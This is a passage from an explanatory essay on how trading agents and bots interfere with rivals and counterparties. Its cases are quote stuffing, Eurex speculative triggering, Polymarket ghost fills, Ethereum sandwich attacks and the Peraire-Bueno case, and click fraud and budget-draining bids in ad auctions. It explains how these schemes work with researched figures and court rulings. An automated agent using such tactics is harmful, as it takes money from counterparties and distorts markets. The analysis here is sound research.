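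In the most realistic version of the random numbers, though, the shares near the top of a channel's list seem to have become busy on the same days, so the regression may have picked up a link that the author had built in. That still supports the narrower point that shares in a channel can move together for reasons unrelated to sabotage. Gai and colleagues also compared shares on either side of an alphabetical boundary and followed shares that changed ticker. The critique does not address those tests, which are harder to explain by a chance grouping of busy shares.

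*Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) provides the longest record of bursts, using Nasdaq data from 2008 to 2016. Gao and Mizrach counted a burst when a share had at least 500 fast cancellations in one minute and that number was 30 standard deviations above the average for the previous 22 days. They excluded any share with a Reuters story on the day before, the same day or the day after, to leave out reactions to news. Bursts peaked at 917 a day in 2011 and fell to about 200 a day in 2013–2016. The table compares the minute after a burst with the same minute a day earlier.

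| Measure on Nasdaq, in basis points | Day before | After a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, median | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Spread, 90th percentile | 121.4 | 154.6 |
| Range of the bid price within the minute, 90th percentile | 43.0 | 111.4 |

Trading volume also rose, which doesn't fit well with the theory that floods of cancellations block trading. It rose even in the 98 most extreme bursts, each with more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute. But volume over a whole minute is a crude measure, because a flood could delay a rival for a millisecond and decide a race without noticeably changing the total. The comparison with the previous day also can't rule out a common cause, other than a news story, for the orders, the trades and the wider spreads.

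Gao and Mizrach also looked for delays in the feed that combines quotes from all US exchanges into one national best price. In 2015, it took fewer than 700 fast messages during a burst to slow this feed by a millisecond, compared with at least 60,000 messages of all kinds across the market. But the effect of the burst was statistically significant in only 11% to 15% of cases, and in 26% to 30% of cases among shares with more than five bursts in a day.

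The fastest firms read each exchange's direct feed instead of the combined one. A delay in the combined feed would therefore mainly hurt slower traders, who are the fast firms' counterparties more often than their competitors. In January 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that exploited price differences between the feeds. The gap was therefore worth money, but the case concerned trading on it, not creating it. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites an average delay of about 1.1 milliseconds in 2015–2016 and notes that the delay has since fallen, which has made the opportunity smaller.

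None of this evidence establishes intent. In the Coscia case, prosecutors had the programmer's testimony and the cancellation rules in the software. Gao and Mizrach had the stock, the minute and the number of cancellations, and their data came from an exchange where traders can post orders anonymously. Message data like those from London would allow a stronger test because they identify the participants. A regulator could check whether the firm that sent a burst then won more races than usual while its rivals' messages arrived late. As with spoofing, even a clear pattern would not prove that somebody had planned it.

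### Batching and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and then fills them together at a single price. In the example of the fund, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel its stale offer. If it doesn't, the snipers have to outbid each other for the 100 shares, which pushes the price towards $50.05. The market maker then receives most of the $5 that a single sniper would otherwise have taken.

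Batching also makes a small delay nearly useless. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, holding up a rival by 10 microseconds changes the result only if its message would have arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens once in 10,000 races. A delay of a full millisecond works once in 100. An attacker that could block a rival for the entire interval would still gain, but that is much harder than winning by a few microseconds. The 17% saving that Aquilina and colleagues calculated is an estimate of what such a design might achieve in London, and nobody has observed it in a market that made the switch.

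A speed bump is a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to incoming messages. Delaying every message equally doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the race. To protect market makers, the exchange has to delay orders that accept an existing quote and let cancellations through immediately. With a one-millisecond bump of this kind, a sniper would have to hold up the market maker's cancellation for more than a millisecond to win, instead of a few microseconds. Snipers would still race each other for any quote the market maker failed to cancel, and could still gain by slowing one another.

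Making the delay random would give firms a new reason to send extra messages, since a firm that submits ten copies of an order has ten chances of a short delay. London's system had a little randomness by accident, and in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived after the first losing message. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that firms were sending duplicates to take advantage of this, probably because the exchange would easily have noticed.

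Exchanges including IEX, the Chicago Stock Exchange and Cboe have proposed speed bumps, and regulators have not agreed on how to view them. One concern is that traders can move to another exchange. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading (trading by people who know something the market maker doesn't) on the faster one. A speed bump could therefore protect market makers on the exchange that adopts it while exposing those on its competitor to more informed trading.

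### How Eurex changed the reward

Eurex offers evidence from a working exchange, although its remedy was neither a batch auction nor a speed bump. On its network, the first part of a message reserved a place on the shared path to the next switch, so firms could gain by starting to send an order before they knew whether they wanted to trade. This practice is called speculative triggering. Deutsche Börse acknowledges that its own design encouraged firms to send messages purely to reserve priority, and that these messages put a heavy load on the trading system. During a burst, messages can arrive faster than the system can process them, and the resulting queue makes it slower to place or withdraw an order, so these firms were delaying their rivals whether or not they meant to.

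In July 2020, Eurex gave firms a way to redirect orders they no longer wanted so that the first network switch would discard them. The number of messages reaching the matching engines fell significantly, and the change removed much of the congestion. But firms could still gain by starting to send orders early, and the number of discarded messages has kept growing.

The French trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that some rivals went much further. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* (2025) reports Mosaic's claim that they gained a head start of 3.2 nanoseconds by sending millions of malformed message fragments a second, which Eurex's monitoring did not count. Mosaic tried the tactic itself over ten sessions in 2024 and says its order arrived first in 28% of races, up from 7%. It put the lost revenue at €75 million a year. Eurex denies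 that anyone broke its rules and says its checks found no abuse. In December 2024, a court in Wiesbaden ruled that Mosaic had no standing to force the regulator to act, so the court made no finding about what the rivals had done or why. Mosaic's test is evidence that the tactic would be profitable, but it comes from a party to the dispute and can't show that a competitor used the tactic.

A year later, Eurex (2025) announced that its message limits on each connection would also cover fragments from 20 April 2026. Its terms set these limits at 30,000 messages a second and 600,000 a minute, so every fragment uses up part of the allowance a firm needs for its real orders. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* expected the change to end the tactic, while Eurex said that it was not banning speculative triggering.

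## Blockchain markets where bots trap other bots

On a stock exchange, a trade is binding once the matching engine has paired two orders, because a clearing house guarantees that both sides will pay. Some blockchain markets have no such guarantee, so a trader can wait a few seconds after its order is matched to see whether the trade was good, and make it fail if it wasn't.

The best-documented case is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Humans trade alongside market-making bots and arbitrage bots, which look for inconsistent prices. Most of these bots are probably scripted. The busiest markets are on whether Bitcoin's price will rise or fall over the next five minutes.

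### Why a reported trade can fail

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding transactions in batches called blocks. It is too slow to run a busy order book, so Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and immediately reports each trade to both sides, before any money moves. A company account, called the operator, then submits the trade to the Polygon blockchain, which adds a block about every two seconds. A program on the blockchain checks that both traders still have what they promised to deliver and that their wallets will accept what they are due to receive. If any check fails, the whole trade is void.

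Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, call such a trade a ghost fill. Some are accidents, as when a bot places several orders at once and can't pay for all of them. But Polymarket's customers controlled their own wallets, so a trader could also cause a ghost fill deliberately, for example by withdrawing its money before the trade settled. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (2026) describes the same weakness, which lets a trader keep the trades that turn out well and void the others.

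Suppose an agent bets $1 at even odds. Normally it wins or loses $1 and breaks even on average. If it can void every losing bet, it wins $1 half the time and gets its stake back the other half, so it gains 50 cents on average. The trader on the other side loses an average of 50 cents on a bet that looked fair.

The agent pays little for this, at most the fee for its own withdrawal. The sender of a blockchain transaction owes a fee even if the transaction fails, but on Polymarket the operator sends the settlement transaction.

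### Two million failed settlements

Shen and colleagues found 2,037,304 failed Polymarket settlements from 15 August 2025 to 15 August 2026, involving 261,156 participants. Polymarket sent an average of 1.75 million settlements a day to the blockchain, so about 0.3% failed over the year, but the failures were clustered in time. In late 2025, a few hundred typically failed each day. On the worst day of 2026, 8.5% of settlements failed, and in the worst hour, on 4 May, 24.3% failed (23,596 of 97,048).

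The researchers attributed 994,196 of the failures (48.8%) to deliberate cancellation. They had no list of known cases, so they wrote rules, checked the results by hand and revised the rules until new samples showed no new patterns. Most rules require both a matching reason for the failure and an earlier action by the trader that explains it. An empty wallet counts as deliberate only if the trader moved the money out after signing the order and another trade did not use it up. Only 143,062 of the 1,069,773 failures for lack of funds met this standard.

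The largest group of failures, 795,628, came from wallets that refused to accept the contracts they had bought. No separate action precedes such a failure, so the researchers inspected the wallets. Of the 6,927 that had refused a delivery, 93.4% had custom code in their delivery handler, compared with one of 285 other wallets sampled. A few returned error messages such as "GRIEFING_ACTIVE".

Two of the researchers checked the rules by independently examining 1,527 randomly chosen cases that the rules had flagged as deliberate cancellations. They disagreed on six, which a third researcher resolved, and the final count of errors was zero. This is good evidence that the rules seldom misclassify an unintentional failure as deliberate. The check doesn't measure how many deliberate cancellations the rules missed, because the sample included only flagged cases.

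The outcomes of the cancelled bets are better evidence that traders cancelled on purpose. Shen and colleagues used each market's final result to calculate what the cancelled orders would have gained or lost if they had settled. Counting each order once, since the same order can match and fail repeatedly, the failures involved 539,843 orders worth $141.3 million. Their owners would have lost a net $103.7 million, or 73 cents per dollar, whereas bets cancelled by accident should come out close to even. If all of these bets had been at even odds, that loss would mean that about 87% of them were losers.

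The $103.7 million is a loss avoided, not a profit. An agent that voids a losing bet breaks even on it and profits from the winning bets it lets settle. Shen and colleagues do not estimate that profit, because much of it went to other wallets that they could not link to the cancellations, or was mixed with ordinary trading. The counterparties missed out on gains about equal to the avoided losses, but many of those bets would not have been made if the agents had been unable to cancel them.

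Deliberate cancellations cost the operator about $162,000 in blockchain fees over the year, or 16 cents each, a tiny fraction of the losses they avoided. Wallets that refused deliveries caused most of these fees, because many of them wasted as much computation as the transaction allowed, and each such failure cost about 45 times as much as an ordinary settlement. The cancellations also affected traders who had nothing to do with the cancelled bets, because when a quarter of settlements fail, nobody can safely act on a reported trade until it reaches the blockchain.

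### Three ways to profit from a failed trade

Cancelling losing bets was probably the most common tactic. In a five-minute Bitcoin market, an agent can bet in the last seconds, have its order matched, learn the result before the trade settles, and cancel if it lost. Shen and colleagues' clearest example is an account that traded in 360 of these markets and cancelled 120 times. Of the 287 positions it allowed to settle, 286 won. All of its matches are timestamped after the result was out, so part of this record may come from picking off orders that other traders had failed to withdraw, as snipers do on stock exchanges. The victims were counterparties whose winning bets disappeared, and the agent did not distinguish between people and market-making bots.

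Luring arbitrage bots takes more preparation. In a race with three skaters, a contract on each skater to win might cost 30 cents. Exactly one contract will pay $1, so a bot that buys all three for 90 cents is certain to make 10 cents. But if one of the purchases is void, the bot has paid 60 cents to gamble on the other two skaters.

In a market on women's short-track speed skating, somebody used ten wallets to post a false opportunity of this kind. When a bot started to build a position in response, the wallets cancelled their orders. The bot had to sell what it was left with at a loss to another wallet, which had placed a low bid in advance. That wallet later redeemed the contracts for $4,415.37. Its profit was smaller because it had paid for the contracts.

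Only this one of the three schemes targeted other bots. It relied on the victim reacting automatically to a price discrepancy, as spoofing relies on automatic reactions to imbalances in the order book. The victim was the trapper's counterparty, and there is no sign that the two were competing for the same arbitrage. The scheme also seems to have been rare. The researchers' percentages for each cancellation method imply about 22,000 deliberate cancellations in markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, or 2% of the total. If the lure works only in such markets, it accounts for at most that many cancellations.

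The remaining scheme collects payments meant for market makers. Polymarket pays liquidity rewards to traders who keep competitive offers in the order book, which normally exposes them to the risk that a better-informed trader will accept those offers. An agent that voids every match can collect the rewards without that risk. One account caused 466 failures in three days, completed no trades and received $4,425.88. In total, 1,567 of the cancelling addresses received $13,397.65 in rewards, an average of less than $9 each. Some of that money may have been for honest offers.

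Here the direct victims were Polymarket, which paid for offers that nobody could use, and the traders who tried to accept them. Honest market makers may also have lost money. In a March notice about rewards for college basketball markets, Polymarket (2026) said payments depend on an order's size, its distance from the middle of the market, and how consistently the trader quotes relative to other liquidity providers. An order had to stay in the book for at least 3.5 seconds to qualify. The daily amount for each market is fixed, so a false offer that earns a share leaves less for the other providers.

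Market makers compete for such a reward, which gives them a reason to remove each other's offers. In *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers*, van Haaster reports that some traders claimed this was happening. They said that when a match failed to settle, the market maker's order could disappear from the book without a trade. An agent could therefore match against competitors' offers, let the settlements fail, and have the market to itself. In one market, the displayed odds reportedly rose from about 0.6% to nearly 30%.

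That would be interference with competitors in the strict sense, and it would earn the market maker both the rewards and the wider spread it can charge when nobody else is quoting. Nobody has confirmed the allegation. Shen and colleagues found that 89% of the failures from emptied wallets were caused by the trader who had accepted an existing offer, which fits the allegation but fits traders cancelling losing bets equally well.

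### Why collectors' markets were safe

Polymarket matches orders on a server and settles them later on a blockchain, an older design that Shen and colleagues trace to 2018. Marketplaces for digital collectibles (certificates of ownership of artwork and similar items) still use it and have the same gap between matching and settlement, but traders there had little reason to exploit the delay. The price of a digital picture rarely moves in those few seconds, so a buyer who cancels gives up a picture still worth the agreed price. A five-minute Bitcoin contract, however, can fall from 50 cents to nothing in the same time.

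The researchers found 167 other deployments of Polymarket's exchange design, on ten blockchains, holding at least $23 million. They confirmed ghost fills on four competing prediction markets and none on the collectibles marketplace they examined. On one of the prediction markets, 17.1% of settlements failed in a single day, but those 1,104 failures were a small fraction of the number on Polymarket's worst day. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to less trading and smaller rewards. One marketplace is a small sample, but the explanation doesn't depend much on it, because an option to cancel is worth little when the price isn't going to change.

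### What Polymarket changed

Polymarket first banned the accounts of traders who openly cancelled matched orders. The traders then hid the cancellation command inside ordinary-looking wallet transactions. Bans were a weak penalty anyway, because a new wallet costs almost nothing. Shen and colleagues linked the cancellations to 47,441 addresses, of which 65.3% appeared in only one failure, and a single source funded 24,539 new wallets in five days. By the test for when interference is profitable, the chance of being caught hardly matters if the penalty is losing a disposable account.

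On 28 April 2026, Polymarket replaced its exchange contracts, the programs that settle trades on the blockchain, and removed a counter that traders had been using to void their orders. Traders switched almost at once to wallets that refused deliveries. The table divides the failures that Shen and colleagues counted, deliberate or not, into three periods.

| Period | Failed settlements | Average per day |
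|---|---|---|
| Old contracts, 15 August 2025 to 27 April 2026 | 1,090,017 | 4,300 |
| First week of the new contracts | 862,423 | 123,000 |
| Remainder, to 15 August 2026 | 84,864 | 820 |

The improvement in the last row came after Polymarket introduced deposit wallets on 4 May. These wallets stop a trader from moving money or withdrawing permission to spend it before a trade settles. The daily failure rate fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days, and averaged 0.04% for the rest of the period. Polymarket was also banning accounts at the time, so the wallets may not explain the whole drop, but earlier bans had produced no comparable drop. However, the wallets give customers less control over their own money, and that control is one of the reasons people use a blockchain market.

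Some traders had prepared for the change. Thirteen wallets created on 3 and 4 May sat idle for days and then caused 4,498 failures on 9 May. According to Coinlive, Polymarket announced that it had banned several clusters of ghost-fill accounts, all created before deposit wallets were introduced, and that the new system would stop their owners from creating replacements in bulk. Polymarket's *Deposit Wallets* now describes the new wallet as the default for trading.

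Polymarket's later changes affected orders before they were matched. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reported that from 5 June, an order that would trade immediately in a short-term crypto or finance market had to wait 250 milliseconds, during which the trader could not cancel it or use the money for anything else. Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle* says the system checks the trader's balance again when the delay ends. The delay resembles the speed bumps on stock exchanges, and on its own it does not affect the seconds between matching and settlement. Polymarket cut the delay on crypto markets to 50 milliseconds on 17 August and raised it to 150 on 4 September, according to its notices.

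A change to the contracts may matter more. In August, Polymarket stopped settling its short-term crypto markets on the price at a single instant. Five-minute markets now use the average over the last 60 seconds. If Bitcoin jumps by $30 two seconds before the end, the average rises by only $1, so the likely winner changes less often while a trade is waiting to settle. That makes the option to cancel less valuable, whether or not Polymarket intended it.

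Since 11 November, the service that passes customers' wallet transactions to the blockchain has rejected any that do not involve Polymarket's own contracts or a short list of approved ones. Failures had become rare by the end of Shen and colleagues' data but had not stopped. Later changes are hard to judge because the notices do not include failure rates, but a July notice still contained an instruction for developers to keep checking each trade until it settles or fails.

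### Bidding for a place in the block

On the Ethereum blockchain, agents compete over the order of transactions within a block. If the same token sells for $100 on one exchange and $103 on another, the first agent to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one gets the profit, and none is left for the next. Pending transactions were traditionally visible to everyone, and whoever assembled the block generally put those offering the highest fees first.

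Shen and colleagues credit *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian and colleagues, 2020) with introducing the idea of maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. The paper describes arbitrage bots outbidding each other's fees in "priority gas auctions" (gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation). If two equally capable bots compete for a $100 profit, each has reason to keep bidding until the fee approaches $100. Most of the profit then goes to whoever assembles the block, and the losing bot may still owe a fee for its failed transaction.

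Bidding more is ordinary competition. Bots compete on price instead of speed, as in the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, but here the money goes to the block's producer. Daian and colleagues also warned that producers have an incentive to rewrite the ledger if reordering an old block is worth more than the normal reward for adding a new one.

Other uses of transaction order cause direct harm. Shen and colleagues cite Torres and colleagues, who distinguish displacement, insertion and suppression. In displacement, a bot gets ahead of another trader and takes the opportunity, often by copying the trader's waiting transaction. In suppression, a bot fills blocks with its own transactions to keep a competitor's out until a deadline passes. Suppression is the clearest interference of the three, because its transactions would be pointless without a competitor. It is also expensive,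 because the bot pays for all the space it fills, so it makes sense only when the prize is large.

Insertion harms a counterparty. A "sandwich" bot detects a pending token purchase, buys the token first, waits for the customer's purchase to push the price up, then sells immediately. The customer pays more and the bot keeps the difference. Most Ethereum traders can avoid some of this harm by sending their transactions through private channels. Private ordering also has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues, also cited by Shen and colleagues, reviewed thirty countermeasures and found that the auction-based ones had introduced a form of censorship.

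### The Peraire-Bueno case

Private ordering also requires someone to keep a block's contents secret until the block is final. Most of Ethereum's validators, the participants who propose and check blocks, use a program called MEV-Boost. Specialists assemble the blocks, and an intermediary called a relay withholds the contents until the validator has committed by signing. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited a bug in this arrangement and made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

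The money came from sandwich bots. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers had offered the bots tempting transactions to sandwich. According to the indictment, as summarised in Steptoe's *From MIT to Federal Trial*, they then secretly inserted and reordered transactions within the block. The bots had bought first, as usual, but could not make the profitable sale that was supposed to follow. They had given up valuable tokens for ones that Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, describes as nearly worthless.

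The speed-skating trap worked in a similar way. Each victim profited by completing several trades together, and lost money when the trapper let one part go through and blocked another. The sandwich bots were counterparties too, and the brothers would have earned nothing without them. The customers whom such bots normally overcharge lost nothing from the brothers' trap.

Ethereum itself penalizes a validator that signs two conflicting blocks by taking some of its deposit. A deposit was 32 ether, then worth about $60,000, so even losing all of it would have cost little compared with $25 million.

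Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* calls the case the first federal prosecution of such a scheme. At the 2025 trial, the prosecution described a "bait and switch" by people posing as legitimate validators. The defence compared the brothers' conduct to stealing a base in baseball, according to Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit*. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors asked for a retrial.

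On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. She ruled that the evidence did not show a material misrepresentation, which the fraud charges required. The brothers had sent the relay a signed block header containing false data, but Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, notes that the false data did not change what the relay did. Clarke also held that signing a header identifies the validator so that Ethereum's economic incentives can work, and rejected the prosecution's broader view that the signature is a promise.

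She added that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". US futures markets do have a rule against spoofing. Clarke did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke a law they were not charged under. The prosecution is probably over, because under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.*, the government cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

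## Ad auctions: draining a rival's budget

The traps on Polymarket and Ethereum took money from counterparties. In search advertising, an advertiser can gain by draining the budget of a competitor it never trades with. When the budget runs out, the competitor's ads disappear from the page, which opens up a better position.

Advertisers compete for the few places near the top of the search results. Wilbur and Zhu's *Click Fraud* cites a report that 62% of searchers never read past the first page of ads and 23% never get past the first few. Advertisers bid on a keyword, such as "satellite phone", and Google holds a new auction each time someone searches for it. In the simplest version, the highest bidder gets the top place, the next highest gets the second, and so on. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks on its ad, and the price of a click is the bid of the advertiser ranked just below.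 Economists call this a generalized second-price auction. Each advertiser also sets a budget, often for the day, and its ad stops appearing once the budget is spent. Since the early years of these auctions, companies have sold software that bids on advertisers' behalf.

### Who gains when a budget runs out

Suppose three advertisers compete for two ad places over a ten-hour day. Customers click on the top ad ten times an hour and on the second ad five times. A bids $2.00 per click, B bids $1.50 and C bids $0.50. A customer's click is worth $3.00 to A, $2.00 to B and $0.50 to C. A gets the top place and pays B's bid of $1.50 for each click. B gets the second place and pays C's bid of $0.50. A's budget is $150, which lasts exactly the whole day.

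Now suppose B's agent makes 50 false clicks on A's ad first thing in the morning. The clicks cost A $75, so A can afford clicks from only 50 customers, and its ad disappears after five hours. B moves to the top place and still pays only $0.50 a click, because C is the next bidder. Outbidding A would have cost B $2.00 a click. C moves up to second place and, if there is no minimum price, pays nothing.

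| Advertiser | Profit on a normal day | Profit after 50 false clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150.00 | $0.00 |
| B | $75.00 | $112.50 |
| C | $0.00 | $12.50 |

B gains $37.50, or 75 cents for each false click, and A loses four times as much. C also benefits without doing anything, as we would expect from Konrad's argument about sabotage. The search engine gains too, collecting $187.50 instead of $175.

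B gains only because A drops out. If A had a larger budget, the same 50 clicks would cost A $75 but leave B in the same position. Wilbur and Zhu use this point to dispute the usual explanation of such attacks, that firms want to raise their rivals' costs. An advertiser gains little from raising a rival's costs if it has to pay for the clicking and its own position doesn't improve.

### Clicking on a rival's ads

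Much click fraud does not target competitors. The owner of a website that carries ads may click on them to increase its own income, and the advertisers who pay for those clicks are its counterparties. Methbot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, was a similar scheme to take advertisers' money. According to Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, its operators rented more than 1,900 servers and used them to load ads on fabricated websites.

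Attacks on competitors have also been for sale. Krebs on Security (2014) described a seller on Russian-language crime forums, known as GoodGoogle, who promised to make competitors' ads disappear from Google. The price was $100 to block three to ten ads for 24 hours, or a flat $1,000 to keep a handful of ads off the page indefinitely, with a three-week warranty. In the example above, removing A for a day would be worth $75 to B, so the daily rate would lose money, but the flat fee would pay for itself in two weeks. The tactic is worth more on expensive keywords. "Mesothelioma attorney" cost an average of $35 a click in the data Wilbur and Zhu cite, so 30 false clicks would use up more than $1,000. The sales pitch doesn't establish that the service worked or how many people bought it, although it had apparently been on offer since at least January 2012.

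Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, reportedly said in 2006 that click fraud corrects itself, because advertisers who realise some clicks are bad will pay less for every click. Wilbur and Zhu's model, in which two advertisers compete for one ad slot, shows when this is true. Suppose 80 customers will click during the period, and the slot is worth $100 in total to one advertiser and $80 to the other. They bid $1.25 and $1.00 a click, and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click, or 80 × $1.00 = $80.

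If both advertisers know that website owners will add 20 false clicks, they divide the same values by 100 clicks instead of 80. Their bids fall by a fifth, to $1.00 and $0.80, so the same advertiser wins and pays the same total, 100 × $0.80 = $80. In general, adding r false clicks to n real ones reduces every bid by the fraction r ÷ (n + r), the share of clicks that are false.

A known amount of click fraud changes nothing when both advertisers expect the same false clicks if they win, but it can change the winner when it is aimed at one of them. Suppose 30 false clicks will fall on the first advertiser's ad and none on its rival's. The first advertiser would then get 110 clicks from a place worth $100 to it, so it bids 91 cents per click. The rival still bids $1.00, wins, and pays about $73 for a place worth $80 to it.

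Wilbur and Zhu also consider a losing bidder who clicks to exhaust the winner's budget. If the winner knows how many false clicks to expect, it sets a budget that covers all of them, so it never drops out and the losing bidder has no reason to pay for clicking. In practice, advertisers don't know how many false clicks websites will produce. A small budget limits the winner's losses on a day with many false clicks, but it is also easier for the rival to exhaust. In one version of the model, the winner sets a budget that lasts only if the websites produce few false clicks, and the rival adds its own false clicks so that the money runs out sooner when the websites produce many.

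Click fraud can lower or raise the search engine's revenue. When two advertisers value the ad slot about equally, uncertainty about website fraud makes the winner cap its budget, and the search engine earns less. When one values the slot far more than the other, it keeps paying despite the false clicks, and the search engine can earn more. Wilbur and Zhu conclude that the industry might benefit from a neutral auditor of the search engines' fraud detection. Advertisers cannot easily check it themselves, because publishing the details would teach people how to avoid detection.

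### Bidding just below a rival

B can also drain A's budget by raising its own bid. If B bids $1.99 instead of $1.50, A's price rises to $1.99 a click, while B still pays C's bid of $0.50. A's $150 budget then buys 75 clicks and runs out after about seven and a half hours. A's profit falls from $150 to $76, and B gains about $18 from its time in the top place. The higher bid counts as interference under the test used so far, because it would not benefit B if A were absent.

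Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, analyse bidding to drain a rival's budget, which Markakis and Telelis, in *Discrete Bidding Strategies*, call competitor busting. The name "vindictive" is a little misleading, since the main motive Zhou and Lukose give is commercial. An advertiser gets a better place or a lower price when a competitor runs out of money. In their model, a bidder hurts a competitor only when doing so costs the bidder nothing in that round.

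They contrast this with earlier work by Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham on spiteful bidding in auctions of a single item, where a bidder will give up some of its own profit to reduce other people's. Its payoff is

own profit − α × rivals' profits

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a bidder would give up anything less than $1 to cost its rivals $2.

B's bid of $1.99 is safe only if A's agent isn't watching, because A can reply by bidding $1.98. B then takes the top place, pays $1.98 for clicks worth $2.00, and earns at most $2 that day instead of $75. A drops to second place, pays $0.50 a click, and makes $125 instead of the $76 it would have made by staying in the top place.

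Zhou and Lukose work through an example of such a fight. One bidder values a click at $1.00 and the other at $0.50, the third-highest bid is $0.10, and second place gets half as many clicks as first. The weaker bidder raises its bid from $0.50 to $0.99, the stronger one drops to $0.98, and they keep undercutting each other until they reach $0.56 and $0.55, where the stronger bidder no longer gains by dropping into second place. After more than 40 rounds, the attack has raised the stronger bidder's price per click from 50 cents to 55. The fight may cost very little, because software can change bids faster than customers click. Zhou and Lukose estimate that even a generous share of the searches for "inkjet" on Yahoo would have produced only about seven clicks an hour.

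When only two bidders are hostile to each other, there is always a set of bids that no bidder wants to change, but there may not be one when three bidders are all hostile to each other. For example, if each of the three values a click at 30 cents and the next-highest bid is 10 cents, then at some click rates at least one bidder always wants to change its bid.

To see whether this happens in practice, Zhou and Lukose collected the top seven bids on 55 keywords related to "inkjet" from Overture, the company that pioneered these auctions. About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart, which they take too confidently as a sign of vindictive bidding. A one-cent gap also appears when an advertiser raises its bid just enough to pass the one below, and a snapshot can't show which advertiser bid last. The software company GoToast sold a bidding rule called Gap Jammer, a scripted agent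 designed to raise the price for the advertiser above, which is better evidence that some advertisers wanted the tactic.

### What courts have decided

The fullest legal record of both tactics comes from *WickFire, LLC v. TriMax Media, Inc*, a case between two competitors that placed search ads for merchants and earned a commission when the ads led to sales. According to Judge Sam Sparks's 2017 order, the jury heard evidence that TriMax's side had clicked on WickFire's ads 4,080 times, for 12 to 14 hours a day over months, solely to make WickFire pay. Even if the clicking lasted only two months, it averaged about five clicks an hour, which a person could do by hand.

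The jury awarded WickFire $2,318,000. Most of this was for ads that impersonated WickFire, but $334,000 was for profits lost because the click fraud delayed a new coupon website by six months. That is about $82 per false click. WickFire's co-founder, Chet Hall, testified that for months he did nothing but deal with the problem, so the clicks may have done more damage by distracting a small firm than by using up its budget.

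In *WickFire, L.L.C. v. Laura Woodruff; TriMax Media, L.L.C* (2021), the Fifth Circuit reversed both parts of WickFire's award. Chief Judge Priscilla Owen wrote that WickFire had not shown that anyone broke a contract because of TriMax, and that its expert had not explained how he arrived at $334,000. She added that the court was not endorsing TriMax's conduct. The case is still the closest thing to a proved example of competitor click fraud, because the court decided the appeal on contracts and damages and did not find that the clicking never happened.

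TriMax had accused WickFire of "predatory bidding", saying that WickFire placed ads directly below TriMax's, bid very high on them until TriMax's budget ran out, and then bought the top place cheaply. WickFire replied that TriMax had never paid more than it had bid and could have done the same. The jury found that WickFire had intentionally interfered with TriMax's contracts but had a colorable right to do so, meaning a good-faith claim to be acting legally. The verdict does not specify which conduct this covered, and the jury may have meant the kickbacks that TriMax separately alleged. On appeal, Owen saw nothing to indicate that WickFire's bidding was illegal, and noted testimony that Google had investigated the bidding and never told WickFire to stop.

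Satmodo, a satellite-phone retailer, accused its competitor Whenever Communications of using automated clicks to exhaust its ad budget. A federal judge in California dismissed most of the complaint (Mealey's, 2017). The computer-fraud claims failed because Satmodo had not explained how the clicks gave Whenever access to its computers, according to *Catching Up On Some Recent Click Fraud Rulings*, on Eric Goldman's blog. But the judge found that temporarily removing a main competitor from the market could count as unfair competition in California. Whenever denied any fraud. It claimed that only 20 of the disputed clicks came from its internet addresses, according to Zapproved's summary of a July 2018 order to let Satmodo inspect Whenever's devices.

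In *Motogolf.com, LLC v. Top Shelf Golf, LLC* (2022), a federal court in Nevada also ruled against a golf retailer, holding that clicking on a publicly displayed ad is not unauthorised access to a computer. It also rejected the argument that a false click is false advertising, because the person clicking makes no statement to consumers. The judge dismissed those claims permanently and left the state-law claims undecided.

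These cases make the expected penalty for an agent that uses the tactic look small. The victim must trace the clicks to a competitor and then prove how much profit it lost. US computer-fraud law has been little help. Bidding high is safer still, because the WickFire case suggests it may be legal.

### How common it is

These cases don't show how often competitors click on each other's ads. In a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies that Wilbur and Zhu report, 42% said they had been victims of click fraud, and 53% of the answers about the type of fraud included clicks by competitors. The agencies were reporting what they believed, and 35% of those surveyed said they were worried about click fraud but had not tracked it. An industry network estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in the third quarter of 2007 might have been fraudulent, but that figure covers every kind of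 click fraud.

Companies that sell protection against false clicks also publish estimates, but their figures are not evidence of how common the tactic is, because they profit from alarm and usually keep their methods secret. Wilbur and Zhu give two reasons why independent measurement is difficult. A competent attacker makes false clicks look like ordinary ones. And if a researcher can detect the fraud, the advertiser probably could have detected it too and claimed a refund, which changes the researcher's data.

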